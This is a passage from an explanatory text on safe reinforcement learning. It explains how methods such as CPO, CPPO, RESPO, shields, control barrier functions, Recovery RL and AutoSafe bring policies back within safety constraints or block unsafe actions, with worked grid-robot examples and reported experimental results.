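This scaling removes the obstacle of the shrinking gradient. If the grid robot chooses the detour in 1% of rollouts, with exact gradients and δ = 0.01, the formula would raise that share to 4% in one update. H is accurate only for small changes, so the line search that follows would limit the share to about 2.7%. The robot reaches 50% detours after about 10 updates, compared with about 900 for the ordinary gradient in the earlier example. From a starting share of 0.1%, the recovery step needs about 11 updates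 and the ordinary gradient about 8,400. The exact ratio depends on the step sizes, but the number of recovery updates hardly grows as the starting share gets smaller.

The same scaling amplifies errors. If b is nearly zero and mostly noise, the step is still full length, but its direction is more or less random.

The recovery step also ignores the return of each alternative. Suppose there were a third route to the floor that avoids the marked cells but takes 30 steps and returns −10. Its cost would be as low as the 10-step detour's, so the recovery step would raise the probability of both routes in the same proportion, even though the detour's return is 20 points higher.

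*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a recovery update that tries to preserve reward. The algorithm, CPPO, first chooses a relative change in probability for each action in the batch, where +0.1 makes an action 10% more likely. Multiplying these changes by the reward advantages predicts the change in reward, and multiplying them by the cost advantages predicts the change in cost. If any set of changes would bring the policy back within the cost budget without a predicted loss of reward, CPPO picks the set that lowers the cost most. Otherwise, it accepts the smallest loss of reward that still moves the policy towards the budget.

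On the two-route floor, every switch to the detour loses 6 points of reward, so CPPO cannot avoid a loss and moves in the same direction as CPO. If the 30-step route were added, CPPO would favour the 10-step detour. CPPO also stays in recovery until the cost falls to a second, lower threshold, which keeps it from repeatedly switching in and out of recovery at the limit.

In a simulated task where a point robot runs in a circle, CPPO without the recovery update earned more reward, but its cost rose to 15, far above the limit. The complete algorithm met the limit in all five tasks tested, with four or six training runs each, while CPO exceeded it in four of the tasks. Xuan and colleagues have no proof that CPPO converges, and their experiments cover policies that drift over the limit in ordinary training, which are easier to bring back than a robot that has settled on the short route.

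### A different goal for each state

CPO and CPPO switch the whole policy into recovery when its average cost is too high. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a policy in this mode makes no progress on reward until it fully meets the constraint. Their algorithm sets the goal state by state, in repeated rounds:

1. Calculate the expected return of the current policy from every state.
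2. Find the states from which this policy never commits a violation.
3. Inside this set, choose the action with the highest return among those that stay in the set.
4. Outside it, choose the action that minimises a *feasibility function* F, which is zero inside the set and positive everywhere else.

Yang and colleagues prove that the set never shrinks from one round to the next, and that each round multiplies the gap between F and its best possible value by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the gap halves every 69 rounds. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states. It also assumes that the algorithm can evaluate every action in every state, which makes an exit that the policy almost never takes no harder to find than any other.

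The choice of F matters a lot for a policy already in a marked area. F could be the discounted sum of future costs or the *constraint decay function*, γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the next violation. With γ = 0.99, the decay function is 0.95 if the violation is 5 steps away and 0.37 if it is 100 steps away. In a marked state, however, N is 0, so the function equals 1 whether the agent is about to leave or will stay forever.

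The summed cost and the decay function give the same feasible set and the same policy inside it, so Yang and colleagues consider them interchangeable. But an agent in a marked area is outside that set. The robot that has to make five right choices in a row to get out can learn to do so with the summed cost. The first round corrects the last choice, the second corrects the one before it, and after five rounds the robot leaves. With the decay function, all actions in the marked area look equally bad, so the robot has no reason to prefer the right ones.

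The version for larger problems replaces the exact calculations with neural networks and uses a variant of the decay function. Yang and colleagues tested it on four control tasks, such as keeping a car in its lane, from a grid of starting states where safety was possible. Over three training runs, it had no violations in any task. Each of the four competing algorithms violated the constraint in at least one task, and CPO did so from every starting state in the lane-keeping task. Because safety was possible from every starting state, these tests don't measure how well the policy gets out of an undesirable region.

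One of the small grid worlds used to test Feasible Policy Iteration resembles the boat in the lagoon. The agent earns reward at checkpoints around a track, and going back and forth over the same checkpoint counts as a violation. Feasible Policy Iteration quickly reached the best return without violations, while a multiplier method was slower and oscillated. The multiplier had to rise until the penalty outweighed the reward, whereas Feasible Policy Iteration excluded an action as soon as it identified that action as infeasible.

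### Returning with the least harm

Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address the return to safety directly. Their method, RESPO, estimates φ(s), the probability that even the safest policy will commit a violation from state s. Averaged over the starting states, it maximises

V(s) · (1 − φ(s)) − V_C(s) · φ(s)

where V is the expected return and V_C the discounted sum of future costs. Where a violation is certain, φ is 1 and only the cost counts. Where the agent can stay safe, φ is 0 and it maximises reward, under the constraint that V_C is zero.

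An earlier method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), minimised the worst future violation instead of the sum of future violations. Ganai and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that an agent outside the feasible set will get back in. If a robot is in a cell with a cost of 3, its worst violation is 3 whether it leaves the undesirable region at once or spends the rest of the run in cells with a cost of 2, but the sum is much lower if it leaves.

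In a deterministic environment with unlimited time, if some policy can get from a state to safety in finite time, RESPO's optimal policy provably does so too, and with the lowest possible discounted cost, provided that the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. If the designer discounts the future too heavily, the agent can learn to stay in the undesirable region. For example, suppose the way out leads through four cells with a cost of 5 each, while staying put costs 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, staying costs 10 in total and leaving costs about 17, so the optimal policy stays. With γ = 0.99, staying costs 100 and leaving costs about 20, so the optimal policy leaves.

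The proof applies to the optimal policy, which training may not find. A separate theorem guarantees convergence only to a local optimum, and only if the value estimates learn fastest, followed by the policy, then φ, then the multiplier. When Ganai and colleagues made φ learn 10 or 100 times faster or slower than intended, the agents earned little reward. If φ learns too quickly, it reflects the current policy instead of the safest one. This is a particular danger for a policy that has settled in a marked area, because its own behaviour makes violations look unavoidable.

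Both parts of the objective mattered in the experiments. Agents that used φ but minimised the worst violation had very high costs. A multiplier method with a budget of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. In a task where a robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. RESPO doesn't limit violations during training, which is left for future work.

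### Giving the cost a slope

A flat penalty gives the robot that needs five right choices to escape no credit for partial progress. If people instead set the penalty at each step to the number of right choices remaining, it is 5 per step at the start and 1 just before the exit, and a right first choice lowers it at once. When each right choice has a probability of 0.1, hardly any batches of 20 rollouts contain a complete escape, but 88% contain at least one rollout that gets past the first choice, so the robot can learn the choices in order.

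Adding a cost can change which policy is best, but adding γ·f(s′) − f(s) to the cost of each step from s to s′ does not, where f(s) is the distance from state s to the edge of the marked area. Along a rollout, these terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state. Achiam and colleagues show that this addition shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The hand-made cost in the AutoCost experiments penalized the robot for approaching a hazard but gave it no credit for moving away. Its terms don't cancel, which may be partly why CPO learned such a cautious policy with it.

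When the distance to the edge isn't known, a program can learn a substitute. In most of their CPO experiments, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This made up for almost all of CPO's remaining errors in meeting the limit. But for an agent already deep inside a marked area, that probability is close to 1 in every direction, so there is almost no slope to guide the agent out.

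Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, avoid this flatness by grading violations. Each state gets a score u between 0 (safe) and almost 1 (severe violation), and the long-term risk is

F(s) = u(s) + γ · (1 − u(s)) · F(s′)

averaged over the next states s′. If u were exactly 1 in a marked state, the second term would vanish and F would be 1 whatever came next, just like the decay function. With u = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, F is 0.5 for an agent that leaves for good at the next step and 0.99 for one that stays. The learner can tell the difference even if every marked cell has the same score.

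Hao and colleagues use this risk estimate to find an update direction that lowers risk. They compare it with the direction that raises reward, remove the parts that oppose each other, and combine what remains. They prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, this update raises the reward and lowers the risk. Such a guarantee cannot cover cases where the two directions are exact opposites. This happens on the two-route floor, where each detour lowers the reward by 6 points, so no update can improve both. In an emergency-braking problem, their method stayed feasible from all tested states and came within 1.05% of the optimum on average.

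AutoCost, from He and colleagues, automates the design of the added cost. A neural network with only 41 parameters computes the cost from the robot's hazard-sensor readings alone. The search starts with 50 random networks. For each one, it trains one agent with CPO and another with a multiplier method, then ranks the networks by how often the trained agents actually enter a hazard. It keeps the best 10% and randomly changes their parameters to produce the next generation. If more than 10% reach zero violations, it keeps those with the highest reward.

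No network in the first generation led to zero violations, but a growing number in later generations did. Training two agents for each of 50 networks over seven generations takes 700 training runs, any of which can include violations, so the search should run in a simulator.

He and colleagues then compared agents that had only the usual 0-or-1 cost with agents that also had the best network's cost added to it. All had a cost budget of zero. In the task used for the search and in three others with a different goal or type of obstacle, both algorithms kept committing violations with the 0-or-1 cost alone. With the added cost, both soon stopped but earned less reward. The same network also worked for a simulated car. For a four-legged robot, it worked only with the multiplier method, because CPO never learned to do anything useful there, with or without the added cost.

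The network had learned to assign a cost to being close to a hazard, so it works much like a safety margin. Of the hand-set margins tested, only the largest also led to zero violations, and it reduced the reward far more than the network did. Neither algorithm ever brought the combined cost down to the budget of zero. The robots still incurred a cost for passing near hazards, but this buffer kept them out of the hazards themselves.

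### Ending episodes and starting them elsewhere

A slope in the cost doesn't help much if the agent earns a high reward in the region. One way to cut off that reward is to end the episode when the agent enters. Sun and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name early-terminated Markov decision processes. If the first marked cell on the short route is 2 steps from the start, the run ends there with a return of −2 and the robot never collects the 20 points. The detour still returns 10, so it's better even without a penalty on the marked cells. The robot at the charger likewise can't stay there and collect 7 points per step.

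Ending the episode in a marked state can backfire if the agent loses points for every step. A robot that hasn't learned to reach the goal loses 100 points if it wanders for 100 steps, but only 2 if it drives straight into a marked cell two steps away. Until it finds the goal, driving into the marked cell is its best option. The designer can prevent this by adding a penalty for ending in a marked state, but this brings back the question of how large the penalty should be.

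Early termination also prevents the agent from practising how to leave an undesirable region. This is harmless if the agent always starts outside the region and nothing can push it in. But if the agent slips, misjudges a turn or starts inside, the policy has no experience of getting out, and its actions there are whatever the network happens to output.

Starting some episodes in or near the undesirable region can give the agent the practice it lacks. Epsilon-retrain does this by starting some episodes near places where the agent has committed violations. The agent can practise avoiding the region when it starts just before it, and leaving when it starts inside. Starting inside also makes it easier to learn an exit that takes many steps, as other ways of varying the starting state do.

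The two techniques can be used in the same training run. If an episode starts outside the region, it ends when the agent enters, so the agent collects no reward there. If it starts inside, it continues until the agent gets out. With a physical robot, someone would have to place it in the marked area deliberately to start the second kind of episode.

### Imitating the good rollouts

Even a policy that usually violates the constraint may do the right thing occasionally. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, sort rollouts into two sets. A rollout is good if its cost is within the budget and its return is above a threshold. It is bad if it exceeds the budget or has a low return. In the simplest version of their method, the policy π then maximises

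λ · E_good[ Σ log π(a | s) ] − (1 − λ) · E_bad[ Σ g(log π(a | s)) ]

The first term makes the actions in good rollouts more likely, the second makes those in bad rollouts less likely, and λ sets the balance between them. The function g limits the second term, because otherwise the learner could improve its score indefinitely by pushing the probability of a bad action towards zero.

In the ideal solution, bad rollouts never occur and good ones keep their relative frequencies. The grid robot that takes the detour 1% of the time would take it every time. Hoang and colleagues prove that this solution meets the budget even if the starting policy doesn't, as long as every rollout over the budget counts as bad. Because each rollout must then meet the budget, the solution also excludes the mixture of routes that an average budget permits.

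The ideal solution may not exist. If wind sometimes blows the robot into a marked cell, the same actions produce both good and bad rollouts, and no policy can keep the good ones while removing the bad ones. Hoang and colleagues developed a practical version that compares how often each state-action pair appears in good and bad rollouts. They report better results than earlier methods on six Safety Gym tasks.

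The good rollouts can come from early in training. An archive can store these detours, and the policy can imitate one of them many times. A person can also drive the robot along the detour, or a backup controller can take over at run time and do the same.

### When no rollout leaves the region

A policy is hardest to bring out of an undesirable region when none of the rollouts in its batches leave that region. The table shows what each remedy does for the grid robot when all 20 rollouts take the short route.

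| Remedy | Effect on the next update |
|---|---|
| CPO's recovery step | None, because all cost advantages are zero and b has no direction |
| CPPO's recovery update | None, because it only compares actions that appear in the batch |
| A cost with a slope | None, because all 20 rollouts pay the same |
| Ending episodes on entry | None, because all 20 shortened runs have the same return |
| Moving away from bad rollouts | Weak, but makes the detour more likely |
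| Imitating archived or human detours | Strong, because it raises the detour's probability directly |

A slope can still work in a large marked area, where some rollouts get closer to the edge than others without leaving. The two-route floor allows no such partial success.

Moving away from bad rollouts works because the probabilities have to add up to 1. If the short route becomes less likely, the detour becomes more likely, even though the robot hasn't tried it. The detour's probability rises in proportion to its current value, so at 1% it rises slowly at first. This method also doesn't favour good alternatives over bad ones. Moving away from everything the robot has tried leads at best to random behaviour, and a robot acting at random almost never makes five right choices in a row. Hoang and colleagues prove that learning from bad rollouts alone doesn't guarantee an improvement in reward,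 and report that it didn't produce a good policy in their experiments.

Restarts are the other dependable option, because they change the data in the next batch. A planner such as Feasible Policy Iteration can also find a way out that no rollout has used, but only if its model of the environment includes that way out. Value estimates from a neural network trained on past data are unreliable for actions the agent has never taken.

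The simplest remedy is often to go back to a policy saved before the agent settled in the region. Suppose the robot took the detour in 10% of rollouts 300 updates ago and takes it in 1% now. With the penalty in place, raising that rate to 50% with the ordinary gradient takes about 110 updates from 10%, but about 900 from 1%. Even if all 300 discarded updates had to be repeated, going back would take about 410 updates in total. The further the policy has moved into the region since the save, the bigger the advantage of going back. The advantage disappears if the robot has since learned something that would take many updates to relearn.

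Returning to an earlier policy requires a saved one that leaves or avoids the undesirable region at least some of the time. A boat-racing agent that learned to stay in a lagoon before it ever finished a race may have no such policy. If people mark a region only after the policies have been saved, they need to run those policies again and count the visits to the region, because nobody counted them during training.

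Whatever led the policy into the region also has to change, or the policy will return by the same path. For the grid robot, that means a large enough penalty. With a constrained method, starting with a higher multiplier helps, as it did in the experiments by Mestres and colleagues. The discarded rollouts are still worth keeping as labelled examples of behaviour the policy should now avoid.

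## How can unsafe actions be blocked before they are taken?

Penalties, constraints and recovery updates change behaviour through training, so the agent can commit violations until they take effect. Blocking instead checks each action before the agent takes it. The policy proposes an action, a checker tests it, and another action replaces it if it fails. Saunders and colleagues used a person as the checker, and later a classifier that imitated the person. Engineers can also build the checker from a model of the environment, a limit on how fast the agent may approach danger, or a learned estimate of risk.

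Any checker has to reject actions that enter the marked region and actions that lead to infeasible states, from which the agent cannot avoid entering it later.

### Shields computed from a rule and a model

A *shield* checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before training starts. This requires a rule that states what must never happen and a model of how the environment can respond to each action.

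The computation starts with all unmarked states and removes each one from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. These removals can leave other states without a safe action, so the step is repeated until no more states can be removed. The remaining states form the *winning region*. The name comes from game theory, because the calculation treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst move the model allows. If the model is exact, the winning region is the feasible set.

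Suppose the grid robot has momentum and is heading straight for a marked cell. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by 1, up to a top speed of 3, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed.

1. At speed 2 and one cell away, the robot can only slow to 1, which takes it into the marked cell. At speed 3 it has the same problem from one or two cells away. The program removes these three states.
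2. At speed 3 and three cells away, the robot can slow to 2, but it is then one cell away at speed 2, a state that the program has already removed. This state goes as well.
3. Another pass finds nothing to remove.

The shield permits every action that leads to a remaining state. When the robot is four cells from the marked cell and moving at speed 2, it may slow down or hold its speed, but it may not speed up to 3. Speeding up would put it in an unmarked cell, one short of the marked one, moving too fast to stop in time.

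Alshiekh and colleagues write their rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must hold at every step or at the next one. A rule can therefore cover a sequence of steps as well as a single state. In one of their grid worlds, the robot was allowed to cross a bomb but not to stay on it for more than two consecutive steps, so the shield had to count the steps it spent there.

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres, and forbids closing it below 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3. Both limits leave a margin of 1 litre. The agent has to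 learn how energy use depends on the water level, which the model does not include.

A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by correcting its choice. The second arrangement also works for a policy that has finished training and was never designed for a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did next.

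In their experiments, computing a shield took 2 seconds or less. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall and learned faster than a car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield enforced rules about when a submarine must surface, and the score stayed about the same. These shields were small because the rules were simple. The car's shield used only information about which walls were within 60 pixels. In general, a shield has to track every combination of rule state and model state, which already came to 602 states for the water tank.

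### Control barrier functions

A program cannot list every state of a humanoid robot whose joints move continuously. A *control barrier function* h replaces the list with a formula. It gives each state a number that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. An action is permitted if

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The nearer the agent is to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. Even if h always fell as fast as the condition allows, it would shrink exponentially and never reach zero.

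The definition also requires that some available action meets the condition, so the choice of h has to account for infeasible states. Consider again the car that can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Its distance x from the obstacle would be a poor choice for h. That distance shrinks at the car's speed v, whatever the driver does with the pedals at that moment, so a fast car near the obstacle would have no permitted action. Subtracting the stopping distance solves the problem:

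h = x − v² / 20

If the car accelerates at a, then h changes at the rate −v − v · a / 10. Full braking (a = −10) makes this rate zero, so a car with h of at least zero always has a permitted action. The condition now gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ 10 · (α · h / v − 1)

The table shows this limit for a car at 10 metres per second with α = 0.5.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
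|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 30 | +5 |
| 25 m | 20 | 0 |
| 15 m | 10 | −5 |
| 5 m | 0 | −10 |

The car has to start braking gently well before the last moment. With α = 1, it could still hold its speed at 15 metres but would have to brake harder later. A car 15 metres away at 80 km/h has an h of about −10, which correctly places it outside the safe set.

A *safety filter* replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. Suppose a robot that controls its velocity directly is 1 metre from an obstacle straight ahead, and its policy proposes moving at 3 metres per second forwards and 2 sideways. If h is the distance to the obstacle and α = 1, the robot may approach at no more than αh = 1 metre per second, so the filter reduces the forward speed to 1 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. With a single barrier, a short formula gives the correction, so the filter adds little computation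 even when thousands of simulated robots train at once.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used such a filter to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation. When the robot was avoiding obstacles, h was its distance from the nearest one; on stairs, h was the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. Training also penalised every proposed action that the filter had to correct.

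The researchers then switched the filter off and ran the policy on the real robot. The robot avoided obstacles even when following its commands would have caused a collision, and it climbed steps 30 cm high. With a policy trained without the filter and penalty, it caught its feet on these steps and stumbled. These were demonstrations, so they give no failure rate. The obstacle barrier also assumes the robot can change velocity instantly, which is only roughly true of a walking robot.

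### Safety critics with a backup policy

Shields and barrier functions require someone to describe in advance how the agent can move. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learn the checker from data instead. Their *safety critic* estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ_risk is a discount factor. A *task policy*, trained to maximise reward without regard to safety, proposes an action. The agent takes that action if its Q_risk is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise, the agent follows a *recovery policy*, which is trained to choose actions with low Q_risk.

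The critic and the recovery policy first train on data that includes violations recorded under controlled conditions, so the agent starts with some knowledge of the danger. For the navigation tasks, a script placed the agent at random positions and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, a script guided the gripper towards the block and added noise. This produced 20,000 steps, 363 of them violations. On this task, 1,000 steps were enough for good results, but performance was much worse without the advance training.

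ε and γ_risk determine how far ahead the checker looks. A violation that is certain to happen in k steps has a risk of γ_risk^k. In a maze task with γ_risk = 0.5 and ε = 0.15, a certain collision two steps away has a risk of 0.25, so the recovery policy takes over, but one three steps away has a risk of 0.125, so the proposed action is allowed. In another navigation task, with γ_risk = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the limit was five steps. A robot that needs more steps than this to stop can no longer avoid a violation when the recovery policy takes over. A higher γ_risk lets the checker look further ahead, but if it is too high, the critic assigns risk to so many states that safe and unsafe ones become hard to tell apart. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both values for each task.

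The Recovery RL paper scored each method by the ratio of task successes to violations during training. In six simulated tasks with 10 runs each, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to steer around printed obstacles using camera images, it was three times as high, over three runs. Most of the competing methods used the same critic and the same recorded violations, but as a penalty or constraint on a single policy. The comparison is therefore good evidence for separating the two policies, although all the methods were tuned for this ratio.

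The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. In the maze and in the block task without moving obstacles, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 83% of them, so either the critic detected the danger too late or the recovery policy couldn't escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a person in such cases when the critic detects danger. This wouldn't have helped on the surgical robot, where the recovery policy was not in control for any of the violations because the critic had failed to detect the danger each time.

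*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) checks the policy before each action by simulating many short futures in a learned model of the environment. If the estimated probability of a violation is too high, a learned backup policy acts instead. This method does not need a hand-written model, but it guarantees only a probability of staying safe for a limited number of steps.

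### Aborting when the agent may not get back

A checker can also test whether the agent could undo an action. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return the agent to its starting conditions. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, its value Q_reset(s, a) estimates the probability that it will succeed after the agent takes action a in state s. When the estimate for a proposed action is below a threshold Q_min, the reset policy takes over from the forward policy.

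At first the reset policy can return only from nearby states. As it improves, more actions pass the test and the agent can go further. A single estimate can be badly wrong in states the agent has never visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues train several estimates from different random initialisations. Suppose three of them give 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and Q_min is 0.4. A pessimistic rule aborts because one estimate is below Q_min. A rule based on the average of 0.47 allows the action, and so does an optimistic rule that aborts only if all three are below Q_min. Pessimism should prevent more accidents but can stop the agent from exploring at all.

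If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person has to intervene, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a *hard reset*. In a small grid world with cells the agent could not leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated pushing task, the method needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training. A simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

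Like Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent can always return, the method protects against unmarked traps but not against undesirable behaviour that the agent can undo. The test can also block harmless actions. In a grid world with two equally good goals, it kept the agent out of the one that was impossible to leave. An agent could not finish a task whose only goal was irreversible.

### What blocking does to learning

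A policy can come to rely on the checker. Suppose the grid robot's two routes begin with the same step, and the checker replaces any proposed move into a marked cell with a move along the detour. The robot then gets a return of 10 whether it proposes the short route or chooses the detour. Both choices have an advantage of zero, so the robot has no reason to learn the detour. If people later remove the checker, the robot may drive straight through the marked cells. A penalty of 1 for the blocked proposal would reduce the short route's return to 9 and give the robot a reason to choose the detour.

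Yang and colleagues measured this dependence for their barrier filter in a simple navigation task, where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
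| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only the filter did worse without it than an agent that had never had one. Nearly all of the ability to work without the filter came from the penalty, since the gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is within the noise for 1,000 tests. The filter's clearest benefit was preventing violations during training. It may also have made the finished policy more robust, as the two success rates were 91.7% and 87.6% when random disturbances were added to the motion. Even the best policy failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it, which is a good reason to leave the filter on wherever it can run reliably.

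Penalising an agent when the shield blocks its proposed action can make it learn a worse policy. In a grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues found that agents penalised this way settled on a suboptimal path. The only shielded agent that found the best path received no penalty and submitted a ranking of three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues also warn that a penalised agent may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on with or without a penalty.

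The designer must also choose which action the learner stores when the checker intervenes. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forwards and the recovery policy turns the robot round. If the learner stores "turn round", its estimate for "drive forwards" never changes, and it may keep proposing the same blocked action. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action, with the outcome that followed, for the task policy. They store the executed action for the critic and the recovery policy, which need to learn what each action does. When they trained the task policy on executed actions instead, it rarely completed the block task.

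But if the proposed action is stored, the policy learns what happens with the checker in place, for example that driving at a wall gets it turned around. This is accurate while the checker remains, and it makes removing the checker more dangerous. The effect of a proposed action can also change during training, because the recovery policy is still learning.

Goodall and Belardinelli describe another problem, in which the two policies repeatedly counteract each other. The task policy heads for the goal through a hazard, the backup policy brakes, and the task policy then drives forwards again, so the agent stays safe but makes no progress. In their tests, returns varied widely until they also penalised the task policy based on predicted costs.

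Frequent interventions can disrupt learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart and move the cart to a target. The target was 0, 10 or 20 cm from the centre of the track, but the backup controller always steered towards the centre. With the two off-centre targets, the rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. At the same time, the error of the learned value estimate rose sharply and learning stalled.

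This happens because such algorithms improve the policy by following the value estimate's gradient, which indicates how a small change to the action would change the return. When a fixed substitute replaces the proposed action, small changes to the proposal don't affect what happens, so this gradient disappears. If the learner instead treats the checker as part of the environment, many different proposals lead to the same outcome and the value estimate can't distinguish between them. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimate then extrapolates badly to actions the agent keeps proposing but never carries out.

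Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead of switching between them:

executed action = (1 − λ) · proposed action + λ · backup action

λ = (e^(p · (1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The margin m is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its edge, and the agent learns the sharpness p. When m is 0.5, the backup's weight λ is 0.38 if p is 1 but only 0.08 if p is 5. With p = 5, λ rises to 0.60 when m falls to 0.1. Random exploration is multiplied by 1 − λ, so the agent experiments less as it gets closer to danger. At the edge, λ is 1 and the backup has full control, as with an ordinary filter.

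AutoSafe had no violations in five training runs on each of four simulated tasks. Hard switching with the same kind of backup also had none on the cart-pole and blood-glucose tasks, and it earned slightly more reward on the blood-glucose task. The methods differed most on the quadrotor, where hard switching averaged 50 violations and a return of 17.5, compared with a return of 740.8 for AutoSafe. On the four-legged robot, returns varied too much between runs to tell which method earned more. Blending seems most useful when the backup has to intervene often.

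Blending also requires that the average of two actions be a sensible action. If the policy wants to pass an obstacle on the left and the backup on the right, the average may lead straight into it. The backup's takeover at the edge should still prevent a collision if the margin is correct.

### What the guarantees assume

Each guarantee depends on a correct model. In the proof for shields, any behaviour that the model excludes counts as a win for the shield, so the guarantee no longer holds once such behaviour occurs. If the inflow to the water tank reached 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres before the valve was allowed to close again, causing the tank to overflow.

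Barrier functions have the additional problem that computers act in steps, while the condition describes continuous time. After k steps of length Δt, Yang and colleagues' theorem for robots that control their velocity directly guarantees only that

h ≥ (1 − α · Δt)^k · h₀ − μ / (α · Δt)

where h₀ is the starting value and μ bounds the error from treating h as a straight line within a step. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter, but with any fixed step the agent may end up slightly outside the safe set. They consider steps of up to 0.01 seconds typically short enough. The theorem also needs h to be a valid barrier function for the real motion. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, a barrier filter allowed violations in all four tasks, from an average of 13 in the glucose task to more than 17,000 for the four-legged robot, so its assumptions can't have held there.

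A shield needs a **correct marking** of undesirable regions as much as it needs an accurate model. If the rule used to compute the shield omits a hazard, the shield permits that hazard every time, however accurate its model is. A learned checker can also miss hazards, as the Blocker did in Road Runner, and training can then push the policy towards them.

Finally, blocking unsafe actions requires **a working backup**. A shield always has a safe action available inside the winning region, but it does not guarantee safety for an agent that starts outside. When the backup is a fixed controller, the agent can do no better than that controller wherever the controller takes over. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (Daoudi, Robu and colleagues, 2023) finds that strict switching is safe but cannot overcome a bad controller, and proposes letting the learner adjust the controller's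 actions. AutoSafe can reduce its backup's influence away from the edge of the safe region, but it still relies on a controller and a safety margin that engineers derive from a model of each system.

A learned backup policy needs no such model, but it protects the agent least early in training, when unsafe actions are most likely. Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee covers the moments after a takeover only once the backup policy has converged, while an untrained task policy is likely to propose unsafe actions from the first step. Recovery RL pretrains its backup policy on recorded violations, but someone must first cause those violations to record them.

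## Can an agent learn where the danger lies without going there?

An agent can sometimes learn about a danger before any violation occurs, because many dangers build up gradually. For example, a rover can measure the slope of the ground beneath it and, if the slope changes slowly, work out how steep the ground could be at most a metre ahead.

### Expanding a known safe set

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm called SafeMDP on this idea. Each state s has a safety value g(s), and the state is safe if g(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent has a map of where each action leads, but it can measure g only where it stands, and only with some error. It also needs two things in advance. One is a set of starting states that are certainly safe. The other is a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits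 how quickly the safety value can change with distance d:

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

The agent then repeats five steps:

1. It measures g in its current state and updates a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s) for every state.
2. It certifies a state s as safe if some state s′ in its current safe set satisfies l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.
3. From the certified states, it keeps only those it can reach and return from without leaving certified ground.
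4. It looks for *expanders*, which are safe states where a measurement as high as u(s) would certify something new.
5. It travels along certified states to the expander with the widest gap between its bounds.

The bounds come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every state, with less uncertainty near past measurements. The agent stops when no expanders are left or when it has measured all of them accurately enough.

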